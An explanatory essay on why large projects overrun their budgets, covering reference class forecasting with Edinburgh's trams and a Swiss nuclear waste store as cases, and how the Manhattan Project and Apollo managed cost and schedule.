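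A cost-plus contract, which pays a company's costs plus a percentage, gives companies less to fight over. It also pays them more when costs rise, so the owner needs enough staff to check every bill. A performance-based contract, under which profit shrinks as costs grow, falls between cost-plus and fixed-price contracts. Forsyth and colleagues suggest tying rewards to what each company controls. A subcontractor might earn a bonus for fitting a roof within seven days of the walls being ready, whatever the date, so it doesn't lose money if the walls are late.

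Owners can also change a contract's terms when they start to cause harm. During the construction of Heathrow's Terminal 5, delays by the concrete contractor were reducing the profits of the steel contractor, which had a fixed-price contract. The airport's owner agreed to reimburse the steel contractor's costs and pay a bonus for reaching milestones. The two contractors then worked together, adding workers to the concrete work and changing the order of the steel work.

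Close involvement by the owner generally seems to help, though the evidence is mixed. Forsyth and colleagues cite a US government study in which reactors cost 35% less when the utility managed construction itself. Those utilities may simply have been more experienced. An earlier, smaller study also found higher costs at six reactors that utilities had designed and built themselves.

### Matching the remedy to the cause

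A project can go wrong for several reasons at once, and a single overrun is rarely enough to tell them apart. The signs below are easier to find by comparing a group of projects or by reading one project's files.

| Cause | Sign in the data | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias | Estimates are too low even when nobody gains from a low figure, and planners' private estimates are low too | Forecast from the outcomes of similar projects |
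| Strategic misrepresentation | Internal files contain higher figures than the published ones, and overruns are worst where someone else pays | Make promoters pay part of any overrun, and have outsiders check the estimate |
| Selection of the most underestimated project | Overruns grow with the number of rival proposals, and fresh estimates rise mainly for the winner | Re-estimate the winner before committing, and allow for more error in the least certain proposals |
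| Changes of scope | The finished project differs from the approved one, and the original parts cost about what planners expected | Settle the design before approval, and price and approve each later change separately |
| Real surprises | The typical project is near its budget but a few run far over, with costs jumping after a particular event | Survey the ground, test new technology early and hold a contingency |

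A popular remedy is to add a standard percentage, called an uplift, to every estimate of a given type. This corrects for optimism if the percentage comes from a good record, but it works less well when estimators know it is coming. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, warns that contractors who expect a 25% uplift could underestimate by 20%. They would submit a £100 million job at £80 million, and the uplift would only bring it back to £100 million, leaving no allowance for optimism. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that a uniform uplift also doesn't prevent selection errors, because it leaves the ranking of projects unchanged. In the example with five roads, the same underestimated road would still be chosen, though the treasury would have a better idea of its cost.

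## Forecasting a new plan from the record of similar ones

Kahneman once joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. Each member privately estimated how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Someone then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. He recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly weaker than most. The team carried on, finished eight years later, and produced a curriculum that schools rarely used.

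The expert in this story knew the record of similar teams but didn't use it until somebody asked. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, retells the story to introduce reference class forecasting. This method predicts a project's outcome from the spread of outcomes in a set of similar completed projects, called its reference class, rather than from the project's own details.

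### From past overruns to a budget

The forecaster collects completed projects similar to the new one, calculates each one's cost overrun and sorts the overruns from smallest to largest. If 80% of the projects ran over by 57% or less, adding 57% (the uplift) to the new estimate should give an 80% chance of staying within budget, provided the new project is typical of its class.

Flyvbjerg (2004), in *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*, calculated uplifts for Britain's transport department from 252 projects in Europe and North America. The uplifts exclude inflation and apply to the cost estimate at the time of the decision to build.

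| Project type | Projects in class | Uplift for a 50% chance of staying within budget | For an 80% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% | 45% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% | 68% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% | 83% |

Suppose planners estimate that a metro line will cost £300 million. For an even chance of staying within budget they need £420 million, for an 80% chance £471 million, and for a 90% chance £504 million. (The 2004 guidance gives £504 million as the budget for an 80% chance, which is a slip that Flyvbjerg repeated in 2006.)

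The higher uplifts are based on very few projects. In a sample of 34 bridges and tunnels, only three or four lie above the 90th percentile, so one more disaster could change that figure substantially.

How much risk to accept depends on who pays if the money runs out. A city with one project and no other funds needs a high chance of staying within budget. Olympic hosts are an extreme case because they must guarantee to cover any overrun, as Flyvbjerg and colleagues note in their study of the Games. For investors with many projects, Flyvbjerg recommends the uplift that gives each project a 50% chance of staying within budget, reasoning that savings on some projects will pay for overruns on others. That works only if the median overrun is close to the mean. For roads the median is 15% and the mean about 20%, so a road agency that used this uplift would run slightly short of money.

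Uplifts also depend on how far planning has advanced. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) calculates separate cost and time uplifts for each of three approval stages. The British data covered only the decision to build, so for later stages Flyvbjerg suggested cutting the uplift in proportion to the money spent. A project that has spent 30% of its budget keeps 70% of its uplift. This rule works poorly for a project in trouble, which spends money faster than it finishes work. Unless someone revises the budget, the rule cuts the uplift just as the project starts to need the extra money.

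The last step is to ask whether the new project is more or less risky than its class. Flyvbjerg would allow a lower uplift only on firm evidence, because this step lets optimism back in. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a more formal version, in which planners make their own forecast and then move it towards the class average. The less predictable such outcomes are, the further they move it. Suppose the class average is an overrun of 45%, the planners expect 5%, and past forecasts of this kind correlated with outcomes at only 0.2. The planners should then forecast an overrun of 37%, which is the class average minus a fifth of the 40-point difference.

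### Deciding which projects to pool

A class needs enough projects to show the spread of outcomes, but broadening it to include more may bring in projects that have little in common with the new plan. In 2004 Flyvbjerg set the minimum at about ten projects, and he and Budzier later raised it to 20 or 30. Only three of the 46 railways in the British class were British. A statistical test found no significant difference between those three and the rest, but as Flyvbjerg acknowledged, a test on three railways can't show much.

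The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric project, used the international record of cost overruns. Canadian projects had smaller average overruns than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Based on the international record, an 80% chance of staying within budget required adding 104% to the estimated cost.

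The choice of comparison projects is harder when a project has no close precedent. Switzerland plans to bury its nuclear waste deep underground, in a project that is part nuclear facility and part mine. The Swiss Energy Foundation, which had already called for a larger safety margin in the official estimate, commissioned a forecast from Oxford Global Projects, *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019). The analysts found cost data for 22 waste stores, 194 nuclear power plants and 31 underground mines.

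| Project type | Number | Median cost overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Stores for high-level waste | 11 | 40% |
| Stores for low- and intermediate-level waste | 11 | 73% |
| Nuclear power plants | 194 | 68% |
| Mines deeper than 100 metres | 11 | 33% |
| Mines deeper than 300 metres | 20 | 0% |

The analysts then tested whether overruns differed between types of project by more than chance would explain. The waste stores did not differ significantly from the power plants, so they pooled the two into a class of 216 projects. The mines as a group did differ from the nuclear projects (p < 0.001), so they left the mines out. Based on the pooled class, a budget would need an uplift of 67% to have a 50% chance of being enough, and 202% to have an 80% chance. Those uplifts give total costs of about CHF 14 billion and CHF 25 billion, which imply a starting estimate of about CHF 8.3 billion. The government's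 estimate was CHF 12 billion, so it had in effect added 45%, which by the study's figures would give it a little over a 40% chance of being enough.

The tests support this pooling less firmly than the analysts suggest. With only 11 projects in a group, even a large real difference can easily fail to reach significance. The shallower mines didn't differ significantly from either type of waste store, so the same test would have allowed the analysts to pool the mines too. And since 90% of the class are power plants, the forecast for a waste store is based mostly on reactors. If the analysts had used only the 11 stores for high-level waste, their median overrun of 40% would have put the cost at about CHF 11.6 billion, slightly below the government's figure. Eleven projects are too few for a reliable 80% uplift, so pooling was reasonable, but the choice of class moved the central forecast by more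 than CHF 2 billion.

This class also shows that the 50% uplift can be far too low for an investor with many projects. The study's full list of uplifts implies a mean overrun of more than 100%, so a government that funded many nuclear projects with a 67% uplift on each would run out of money.

### Edinburgh's trams

The first recorded use of the British uplifts was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Arup reviewed the plan for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for the Scottish Parliament. The promoters had estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for contingency and optimism, for a total of about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the basic estimate and found that the project would need a budget of £357 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. Arup warned that even these figures were probably low, because the project hadn't reached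 the stage for which Flyvbjerg had calculated the uplifts.

The city later reorganised its plans and decided to start with a line from the airport to Newhaven, so Arup's figures can't be compared directly with the final cost. But the promoter of the new line, a council-owned company called tie, could have used the same rail uplifts and didn't. According to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), in 2005 tie instead classed the tramway as "standard civil engineering", a category whose data came from three road projects. This gave an uplift of 44%, which tie cut to 24% because it was making progress in managing 237 identified risks.

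In the final business case of 2007, the company dropped the uplift and relied on a computer simulation of its list of risks. The simulation indicated that an allowance of 15% on construction costs would give a 90% chance of staying within budget. The 2004 uplift for the same chance was 68%. Such a simulation takes the inside view, because people have to supply the list of risks and estimate the likelihood and cost of each.

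The company argued that its allowance was more cautious than the official rule, which was to take the average simulated cost of the risks and add 6% of the resulting total. Flyvbjerg and Budzier found that, for the two planned phases together, the average was £38.6 million and the 6% was £34.0 million. The rule therefore required £72.6 million, but the company had allowed £51.6 million.

Even £72.6 million would have been only 14% of the base cost. Flyvbjerg had measured the uplifts from the final decision to build, but officials applied them to an earlier stage because they assumed most of the risk would be gone by the final business case. The allowance under the official rule was therefore also far too low, and following the rule would not have kept the project within budget.

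| Airport to Newhaven | £ million |
|---|---|
| Estimate in the 2007 business case | 498 |
| Council's budget | 545 |
| 2007 estimate plus 40% | 697 |
| 2007 estimate plus 57% | 782 |
| Final cost of a shortened line | 836 |
| Expected cost of the full line | more than 1,043 |

The last two figures come from the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations*. The line opened in May 2014, almost three years late, and ran only as far as York Place in the city centre. The comparison with the uplifts is rough, because the uplifts exclude inflation and the inquiry's total includes items such as compensation to businesses and the cost of extra borrowing. Flyvbjerg and Budzier put the overrun at 52% after adjusting for inflation, which is within the 57% uplift, but their figure is for the shortened line, and they calculated it before the inquiry published its higher total.

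A proper forecast might still have been too low for the full line, but it would have given the council a good reason to hesitate. The budget was only 9% above the estimate, while 60% of the railways in the 2004 class had overrun by more than 33%. The business case also gave a benefit-cost ratio of 1.77, which a 57% increase in costs would cut to 1.13 even if the line attracted all the forecast passengers.

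The company had justified its low allowance on the grounds that it would finish the design and move underground pipes and cables before construction, then pass most of the remaining risk to the builders. The inquiry considered this plan sensible. But the company signed the main contract in May 2008 with neither job finished, and so kept much of the risk. In one 700-metre stretch of street, 302 pipes and cables were still in the way after the contractor had supposedly cleared them.

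The company's figures weren't always honest either. After the contract was signed, an employee cut the allowance for delay by £1.3 million, as instructed. He told colleagues he had "pockled the spreadsheet", meaning fiddled it, and doubted that council officials would notice.

In *The Inquiry Report*, the inquiry's chair, Lord Hardie, recommended that outside experts review the risks at each stage and that officials update the uplifts at least every five years. He also wanted the official classes to refer specifically to light rail. Flyvbjerg and Budzier had advised against a class made up only of light rail projects, because light rail overruns were statistically similar to those of other railways and a separate class would throw away useful data.

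### Projects that seem to have no precedent

Managers can avoid this kind of forecasting by deciding that their project is unlike any other. Flyvbjerg named this uniqueness bias in 2014 and argued that it stops managers from learning because they think they have nothing to learn from other projects. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than others. This doesn't prove that the belief causes the poor results, since unusual projects are probably harder and some of these managers may have been right that theirs were unusual.

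Often, though, a project is new only to the people running it. The tramway was the largest project Edinburgh's council had undertaken in living memory, but many other cities had built tramways. Flyvbjerg argues that such projects benefit most from comparison with similar projects elsewhere, because the local team has no experience to correct its optimism.

A few projects lack precedents. Locatelli says the method doesn't apply to nuclear plants with radically different designs, and plans directed by AI have the same problem. A forecaster can still compare parts of such a project with past work. For projects that combine several types of work, Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance is to apply a separate uplift to each part. Suppose a £500 million plan consists of £300 million of railway and £200 million of road. For an 80% chance of staying within budget, the uplifts are 57% for rail and 32% for road,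 which add £171 million and £64 million and bring the total to £735 million. This total leaves out the risk that the parts won't work together, and their combination may be the most novel thing about the plan.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Flyvbjerg's 2006 case for reference class forecasting rested on psychological experiments rather than on trials with real projects. In one, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group first had to state their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average expectation was 20% lower. That was still too high, and predicting grades is very different from estimating the cost of a railway. He couldn't have drawn on past practice, because none of the several hundred transport forecasts his team had reviewed used the method.

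Later data, though only a partial check, suggest that the 2004 uplifts were too low. According to those uplifts, a railway had a 5% chance of running over budget by more than 80%. Among the 63 light rail projects that Flyvbjerg and Budzier had collected by 2018, 6% ran over by at least 143%. They also found that the rail uplift for an 80% chance of staying within budget should be higher than the 2004 figure. The original set of projects was too small to show how bad the worst cases could be. A later revision for the British government added data from more than 6,500 projects, according to the Department for Transport's *Peer review of optimism bias research report*.

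A direct test would be to count how many new projects stay within budgets set to have an 80% chance of being enough. About 80% should. If nearly all did, either the uplifts would be too generous or managers would be cutting scope to fit. Generous budgets can also raise the final cost, because contractors and managers who know about a reserve have less reason to economise. Flyvbjerg therefore recommends making local promoters pay part of any overrun.

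Machine learning could extend the method by weighting past projects according to how closely they resemble the new one in size, terrain or type of contract. But it would need far more data than exists for most types of project. A model that used ten characteristics to learn from the 46 railways of 2004 would have fewer than five projects per characteristic, and could easily fit chance patterns instead of real ones. A language model's cost estimate from a project's own documents would be an inside view, unless the model also had the record of similar projects. A fair test would compare either kind of forecast with a simple uplift from the reference class, because promoters' own estimates are too easy to beat.

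## How the Manhattan Project reached its goal

In December 1942 Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, asked President Roosevelt to approve a full programme to build an atomic bomb, which he estimated would cost about $400 million. The programme, the Manhattan Project, cost about $2 billion. Even allowing for wartime inflation, that overrun is worse than the average for dams with extreme overruns. But the project exploded a bomb in July 1945, two and a half years after Roosevelt's approval. The bomb used materials that barely existed at the time of that approval.

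### What Bush promised

In *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), which he signed for the committee in charge, Bush wrote that too many factors were unknown to estimate the cost even approximately. He saw an extremely small chance of producing bombs before June 1944, a somewhat better chance before January 1945, and a good chance by the end of June 1945. The first bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, about two weeks after the last of those dates. The report's summary gave a more hopeful best estimate of the end of 1944 or the beginning of 1945, which would make the bomb about six months late. By either estimate, the project kept to its schedule far better than to its budget, largely because its managers spent money to save time.

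Before the $400 million figure, a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated in November 1941 that separating the uranium for a bomb would cost $50–100 million, according to OSTI, the US government's office for scientific and technical information. The separation plants alone eventually cost about $1.0 billion, ten to twenty times as much.

The think tank Brookings breaks down the spending to the end of 1945 as follows.

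| Site or purpose | Cost ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% |
| Government overhead | 37 | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% |

The US Department of Energy's history of the project (2010) puts the final cost at about $2.2 billion, between 4.7 and 5.5 times Bush's figure. Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the explosive material, took 84% of the money in the table. In *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein suggests that the bomb was therefore more a project of industrial production than of scientific research.

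### Several routes to the same material

An atomic bomb needs a material whose atoms split when neutrons hit them and release more neutrons, which split further atoms in a chain reaction. The two candidates were uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is hard to separate from the rest because its atoms weigh about 1% less. Plutonium is easier to separate, but producing it requires a nuclear reactor, and none existed until December 1942.

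The managers had several ways to separate uranium. Gaseous diffusion pumps uranium gas through a barrier with millions of tiny holes, which the lighter molecules pass through slightly more often. The electromagnetic method uses magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply.

Expert opinion on which method was best kept changing, so a manager forced to pick one would have chosen differently depending on the year. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a British committee recommended gaseous diffusion in 1941 and dismissed the other methods. By November 1942, after trouble with the barrier, American committees ranked it behind both the electromagnetic plant and the first plutonium reactors. A few weeks later, a team of reviewers ranked it first. In 1944 even the British gave up on it. By mid-1945, according to *The origin of Iraq's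 nuclear weapons program*, gaseous diffusion had proved cheaper than the electromagnetic method, and the government began shutting down the electromagnetic plant soon after the war.

In a 1942 letter, James Conant, a chemist who worked closely with Bush, warned that anyone who dropped some of the methods might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) treats the letter as a classic argument for parallel development, which means pursuing several technical routes to one goal because nobody knows which will work.

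Suppose each route has an independent 50% chance of working in time. Two routes then give a 75% chance that at least one works, three give 88% and four give 94%. Each extra route adds less than the one before, and economists at the RAND Corporation concluded in the 1950s that there was little to gain beyond three or four. This calculation fits the bomb because it needed only one source of material. A Moon landing needs every system to be ready, so each additional system that might not be ready lowers the chance of success.

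The routes weren't fully independent, though, because every plant would have been too small if a bomb had needed ten times as much material as expected. In October 1942 Leslie Groves, the army general who had just taken charge, asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they had estimated the amount needed. He expected them to say within 25% or 50%, but they said within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

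Groves went ahead with the plants anyway, and for uranium he skipped the pilot stage, in which engineers test a process on a small scale. This caused problems at Y-12, the electromagnetic plant. When workers started the first production unit in autumn 1943, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets. Groves shut the unit down in December. The first four units didn't run together until April 1944, four months late. Modern weapons programmes that start production before they finish testing face the same kind of rework. Groves accepted the risk because he valued time above money, and because trouble in one plant would not stop the others.

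Wellerstein's figures separate building costs from running costs, so they can be set beside Bush's estimates for each type of plant.

| Type of plant | Bush's estimate ($ million) | Cost to build ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 150 | 458 | 3.1 |
| Plutonium | 100 | 340 | 3.4 |
| Electromagnetic | 10 | 301 | 30 |
| Heavy water | 20 | 16 | 0.8 |

Bush's estimate already included all these routes, so parallel development doesn't by itself explain the overrun. The thirtyfold increase came mostly from a change of scope. Bush had proposed a small electromagnetic plant to make samples, and Groves turned it into a full production plant, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. The diffusion plant cost three times its estimate even though Groves left out its most difficult section. The heavy water was a backup in case graphite didn't work in the Hanford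 reactors. Graphite worked, so the project hardly used the heavy water.

### The plutonium gun fails

Los Alamos also worked on more than one bomb design. A gun bomb fires one piece of fissile material into another to form a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction. In an implosion bomb, surrounding explosives squeeze a ball of fissile material until the reaction starts.

The original plan relied on a gun working with either uranium or plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, put most of the effort into a plutonium gun, since a uranium gun would then need only minor changes. A small group worked on implosion as a backup.

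The laboratory had measured plutonium using tiny samples made in a particle accelerator. In April 1944 it received the first samples from a reactor, and their atoms split spontaneously five times as often. The neutrons this released would start the chain reaction before the bomb's two pieces of plutonium had fully joined, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the physicist Emilio Segrè had confirmed the result. Hanford was about to produce large amounts of plutonium, and nobody had a working design for a bomb that could use it.

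On 20 July, Oppenheimer ordered "all possible priority" for implosion, while protecting all essential work on the uranium gun (Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*). Within four weeks he had set up two new divisions to develop the implosion bomb. His staff stopped purifying plutonium for the gun, but he kept the option to resume in case the measurements were wrong. He told Groves that for the next month they should be able to resume without losing more than a month.

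Implosion, the back-up, was ready to take over because people had improved it before anyone needed it. The mathematician John von Neumann made important suggestions in late 1943, and *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021) dates the leaders' serious interest in implosion to the start of 1944. The early work was also cheap, since the implosion group was then a small part of Los Alamos, and all of Los Alamos cost 4% of the project's total. Yet that work kept the 21% spent on Hanford from being wasted.

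The warning came in time because the plutonium route did have something like a pilot plant. One committee had wanted to skip it, but DuPont, the chemical company building the reactors, wanted a smaller plant at Oak Ridge first. The Oak Ridge reactor made the samples that exposed the problem. Hanford's first separation buildings weren't finished until December 1944, so without those samples, Los Alamos would probably have discovered the problem at least eight months later.

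Implosion was still very hard because the explosives had to squeeze the plutonium evenly from every side, which nobody had done before. The scientists tried several approaches to each part of the problem and settled the design around the end of February 1945. Most of them wouldn't trust it in combat without a full test, partly because a dud could hand the enemy a supply of plutonium. Two days before the test, they set off a copy without plutonium, and the first results suggested that the real bomb would fail. But on 16 July 1945, in the test called Trinity, the real bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT.

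### The enrichment plants fall short

The managers at first treated the enrichment methods as competitors, each of which might produce weapons-grade uranium alone. In late summer 1943 Groves decided that the gaseous diffusion plant, known as K-25, would enrich uranium only to about 50% and that Y-12 would finish the job. By early 1944 neither plant could produce weapons-grade uranium alone, because Y-12 kept breaking down and nobody could make a good enough barrier for K-25. By that spring even Groves's plan to combine them looked doubtful.

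The backup method that helped most came from outside the project. Philip Abelson, a physicist working for the Navy, was developing thermal diffusion, which uses temperature differences to separate uranium isotopes. Bush and Conant had judged it too slow in 1942. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb project, so Groves knew little about Abelson's progress until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944. The method could enrich uranium only slightly, but Oppenheimer suggested feeding the product to the other plants for further enrichment.

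Even slight enrichment helps. If thermal diffusion raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.72% to 0.9%, each batch entering the next plant contains 25% more uranium-235, so the same machines can produce roughly 25% more enriched uranium.

Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant with 2,142 separation columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's earlier plant. The new plant used steam from the power station already under construction for K-25 and began production in early 1945. By April the engineers had settled on thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then Y-12 as the sequence that worked best. The thermal plant cost $16 million, less than 1% of the project's total.

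Uranium output still fell far short of the plan. Bush's reviewers had wanted 25 kilograms of uranium-235 a month, but Y-12 produced about 6 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a month in the first half of 1945. By August the project had one uranium bomb. Carr argues that only plutonium and implosion could supply more bombs quickly.

### Combining routes instead of choosing one

Economists had used the Manhattan Project to explain parallel development long before Lenfle. In 1959 Richard Nelson of RAND argued that early studies are cheap, so a sponsor should start several and drop the weaker ones as estimates improve. In his account, the managers' main job is to choose a winner at the right time.

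Lenfle objects that this leaves out what saved the project in 1944. Oppenheimer moved people from the gun design to implosion without abandoning the gun. Groves combined rival enrichment methods and added one his colleagues had rejected. Lenfle concludes that parallel routes are valuable partly because managers can rearrange them as they learn, which matters most when they can't list the possible problems in advance. A list of risks, like the 237 that Edinburgh's tram company identified and priced, can include only problems that someone has thought of.

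The plutonium crisis fits this description only partly. Scientists knew early on that spontaneous fission could ruin a gun-type bomb, but they couldn't find out how severe the problem would be in reactor-made plutonium until a reactor had made some. Lenfle describes a pure race between methods until the summer of 1944, but Groves had started combining K-25 with Y-12 a year earlier. The earlier date supports Lenfle's broader argument, since managers were changing how they used the methods well before the crisis forced them to.

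Combining routes isn't always possible. As Lenfle points out, the enrichment plants all produced uranium, enriched to different levels, so one plant could feed another without a redesign. The uranium and plutonium bombs couldn't be combined in this way, and the project had to carry both through to the end.

This way of working breaks the usual rules of project management, which require a team to fix its goal at the start and finish each phase before beginning the next. Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* that the profession adopted those rules later and lost some of its ability to handle novelty. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes their observation that experienced project managers react with distaste when they hear how the bomb was built.

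### The conditions it worked under

The project had first claim on scarce resources. Bush wrote that without the highest priority for materials and staff, delays might make the work useless to the war effort. When copper for Y-12's magnets ran short, the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury.

Groves also had unusual authority. He and Oppenheimer were among the few people who could see the whole effort, and Lenfle thinks nobody could have managed the parallel routes without such an overview. In October 1942 Groves gave the Chicago scientists a week to settle on a reactor design, on the principle that a wrong decision was better than none. Contracts rarely constrained him. DuPont worked for its costs plus one dollar, so overruns did not affect its profit.

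The project kept its funding because secrecy left hardly anyone able to object. According to Wellerstein's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011), Bush told Roosevelt that defending the budget before a congressional committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The administration eventually told a few members of Congress, who helped to pass the funding. Harry Truman, then a senator, tried to investigate without success. The project's cost rose fivefold before it had produced anything, which would have made an open project much easier to cancel. But in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein points out that the secrecy also hid the overruns from scrutiny and failed to keep out Soviet spies.

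Success was also easy to recognise. A bomb either explodes with enormous force or it doesn't, and instruments at Trinity measured the result. Groves couldn't turn a failed test into a pass by relaxing the rules, whereas the officials in charge of Queensland's hospital payroll could.

### How much was money and luck

The project succeeded partly because of its methods, not only because it was rich and lucky. Money did matter, since the enrichment plants cost about $1.0 billion, more than half the total, and someone who had known in 1942 that plutonium and implosion would work could have left them out. Few sponsors could afford such an expensive backup. But by July 1944 the implosion group had already done a year of work, which the project could not have bought at that point with any amount of money.

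The project was also lucky that the Navy happened to be developing the missing enrichment method and that implosion worked in its first full test. Before the project made plutonium in quantity, nobody could be certain that plutonium would explode. But parallel development made the project less dependent on luck. If Trinity had failed, the uranium bomb would still have been nearly ready, and its designers were so confident in it that they didn't plan a full test.

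One success can't show how often the approach works, especially since the project also had a large budget, which makes the effect of the method hard to isolate. Lenfle denies that the wartime setting limits his findings, because other projects also face unforeseeable problems. His argument is convincing for cheap back-ups that many sponsors could afford, such as the early implosion group or the thermal diffusion plant, but less convincing for building several full-scale factories at once. In the later paper *Has Megaproject management lost its way?*, Lenfle and Loch (2017) accept that the same methods might not produce some of these past successes today, because big projects then served national priorities and had fewer competing interests to satisfy.

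The project also continued after its original purpose was gone. The Americans hurried at first because they feared a German bomb, and in 1942 Bush thought Germany might be as much as a year ahead. Germany never began a production programme, and it surrendered ten weeks before the Trinity test. The aim had already changed by April 1945, when Groves told the secretary of war in *Atomic Fission Bombs* that the bomb should be decisive in winning the war quickly. In August the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, killing many tens of thousands of people, mostly civilians. Historians still disagree about how much the bombings contributed to Japan's surrender.

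## How Apollo reached its goal

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the decade ended. By then one American had been in space, for 15 minutes. Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed on 20 July 1969, five months before the deadline. Unlike the builders of the atomic bomb, NASA worked in public and had to ask Congress for money every year.

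Careful wording made the deadline easier to meet. Robert Seamans, then NASA's general manager, recalls in *Project Apollo* (2005) that a draft of the speech promised a landing in 1967. James Webb, NASA's administrator, asked the president's speechwriter for a looser date, and they settled on "within the decade". NASA kept 1967 as its internal target. A landing at the end of that year would have come 79 months after the speech, but the actual landing came after 98 months. Apollo therefore met its public deadline but took 24% longer than NASA had planned internally.

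### What Webb added to the estimate

In February 1961 a group under George Low, NASA's head of human spaceflight planning, estimated that a landing would cost $7 billion. It expected the landing in 1968 or 1969 if spacecraft could meet and dock in orbit. The group got the date right but greatly underestimated the cost, partly because it allowed far too little for buildings and operations. A larger study under William Fleming, finished three weeks after Kennedy's speech, put the cost at $12 billion.

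Webb used a higher figure, $20 billion. Butts and Linton (2009), in *NASA's Joint Confidence Level Paradox*, say that managers first raised the $7 billion estimate to between $10 billion and $12 billion. Within hours, Webb applied what he called an "administrator's discount" to his experts' ability to predict costs, and sent Vice President Johnson the $20 billion figure. Seamans recalls in his autobiography, which Butts and Linton cite, that his colleagues were aghast. *Costs of Apollo and the Shuttle Program*, which summarises a biography of Webb, says the estimate rose from $10 billion to $13 billion before Webb gave Congress the $20 billion figure.

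Other evidence supports the substance of this story but not its order of events. According to *Reevaluating NASA's Priorities*, Webb had already told Kennedy in mid-April that a landing would cost more than $20 billion, two months before Fleming's study was finished. In the LBJ Presidential Library's *Interview I* (1969), Webb said NASA had been clear from the beginning that the total would be $20 billion to $40 billion, though by then he had reason to remember a high figure. Johnson's reply to Kennedy of 28 April 1961, which The Black Vault reprints, gives only the extra cost of a faster space programme, about $1 billion a year for ten years. That fits a total of $20 billion, because NASA's existing plans already included large rockets and early work on Apollo.

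Webb used a figure well above his engineers' estimates, but the sources disagree about when he first used it and who heard it. His $20 billion was 67% higher than Fleming's $12 billion, though he had no reference class on which to base the increase.

Apollo's final cost also depends on what is counted. Casey Dreier of the Planetary Society, which promotes space exploration, worked through NASA's budget submissions year by year in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap* (2019) and found $20.6 billion in direct costs between 1960 and 1973. Facilities, salaries and other overheads bring the total to $25.8 billion, close to the $25.4 billion that NASA reported in 1973. Including the Gemini flights and the robotic Moon probes, which prepared the way for Apollo, raises it to $28 billion.

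| Estimate | Overrun on direct costs ($20.6bn) | With facilities and overheads ($25.8bn) | With Gemini and probes ($28bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low's group, $7bn | 194% | 269% | 300% |
| Fleming's study, $12bn | 72% | 115% | 133% |
| Webb, $20bn | 3% | 29% | 40% |

Apollo cost well under Webb's upper figure of $40 billion by any of these counts. The 29% overrun is probably the fairest single figure, because Kennedy had heard a price of $20 billion and Fleming's study shows that planners meant their totals to cover launch sites and other buildings. That figure includes five landings after the first. It also includes inflation, and if prices averaged 10% above their 1961 level when NASA spent the money, the overrun falls to about 17%. By this measure Apollo had a smaller overrun than the average railway, but the engineers' own estimates were as poor as those for many dams and nuclear plants.

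### Leaving the return ship in orbit

NASA had three main ways to reach the Moon. It could fly straight there on an enormous new rocket called Nova, which Low's group expected to take an extra one to two years. It could launch two or three smaller rockets and join their payloads in Earth orbit. Or it could send one spacecraft into orbit around the Moon and land only a small part of it, while the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home stayed in orbit. The small craft would have to rejoin the main one, so engineers called this lunar orbit rendezvous.

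The saving comes from fuel. Descending from lunar orbit and climbing back each take a change in speed of nearly 2 kilometres a second. With the fuels Apollo used, a craft must start each step with about 1.9 times the mass it has at the end. Every tonne that goes down and comes back therefore needs about 3.6 tonnes in lunar orbit at the start, before counting tanks and engines. Leaving a tonne of heat shield in orbit saves about 2.6 tonnes of fuel.

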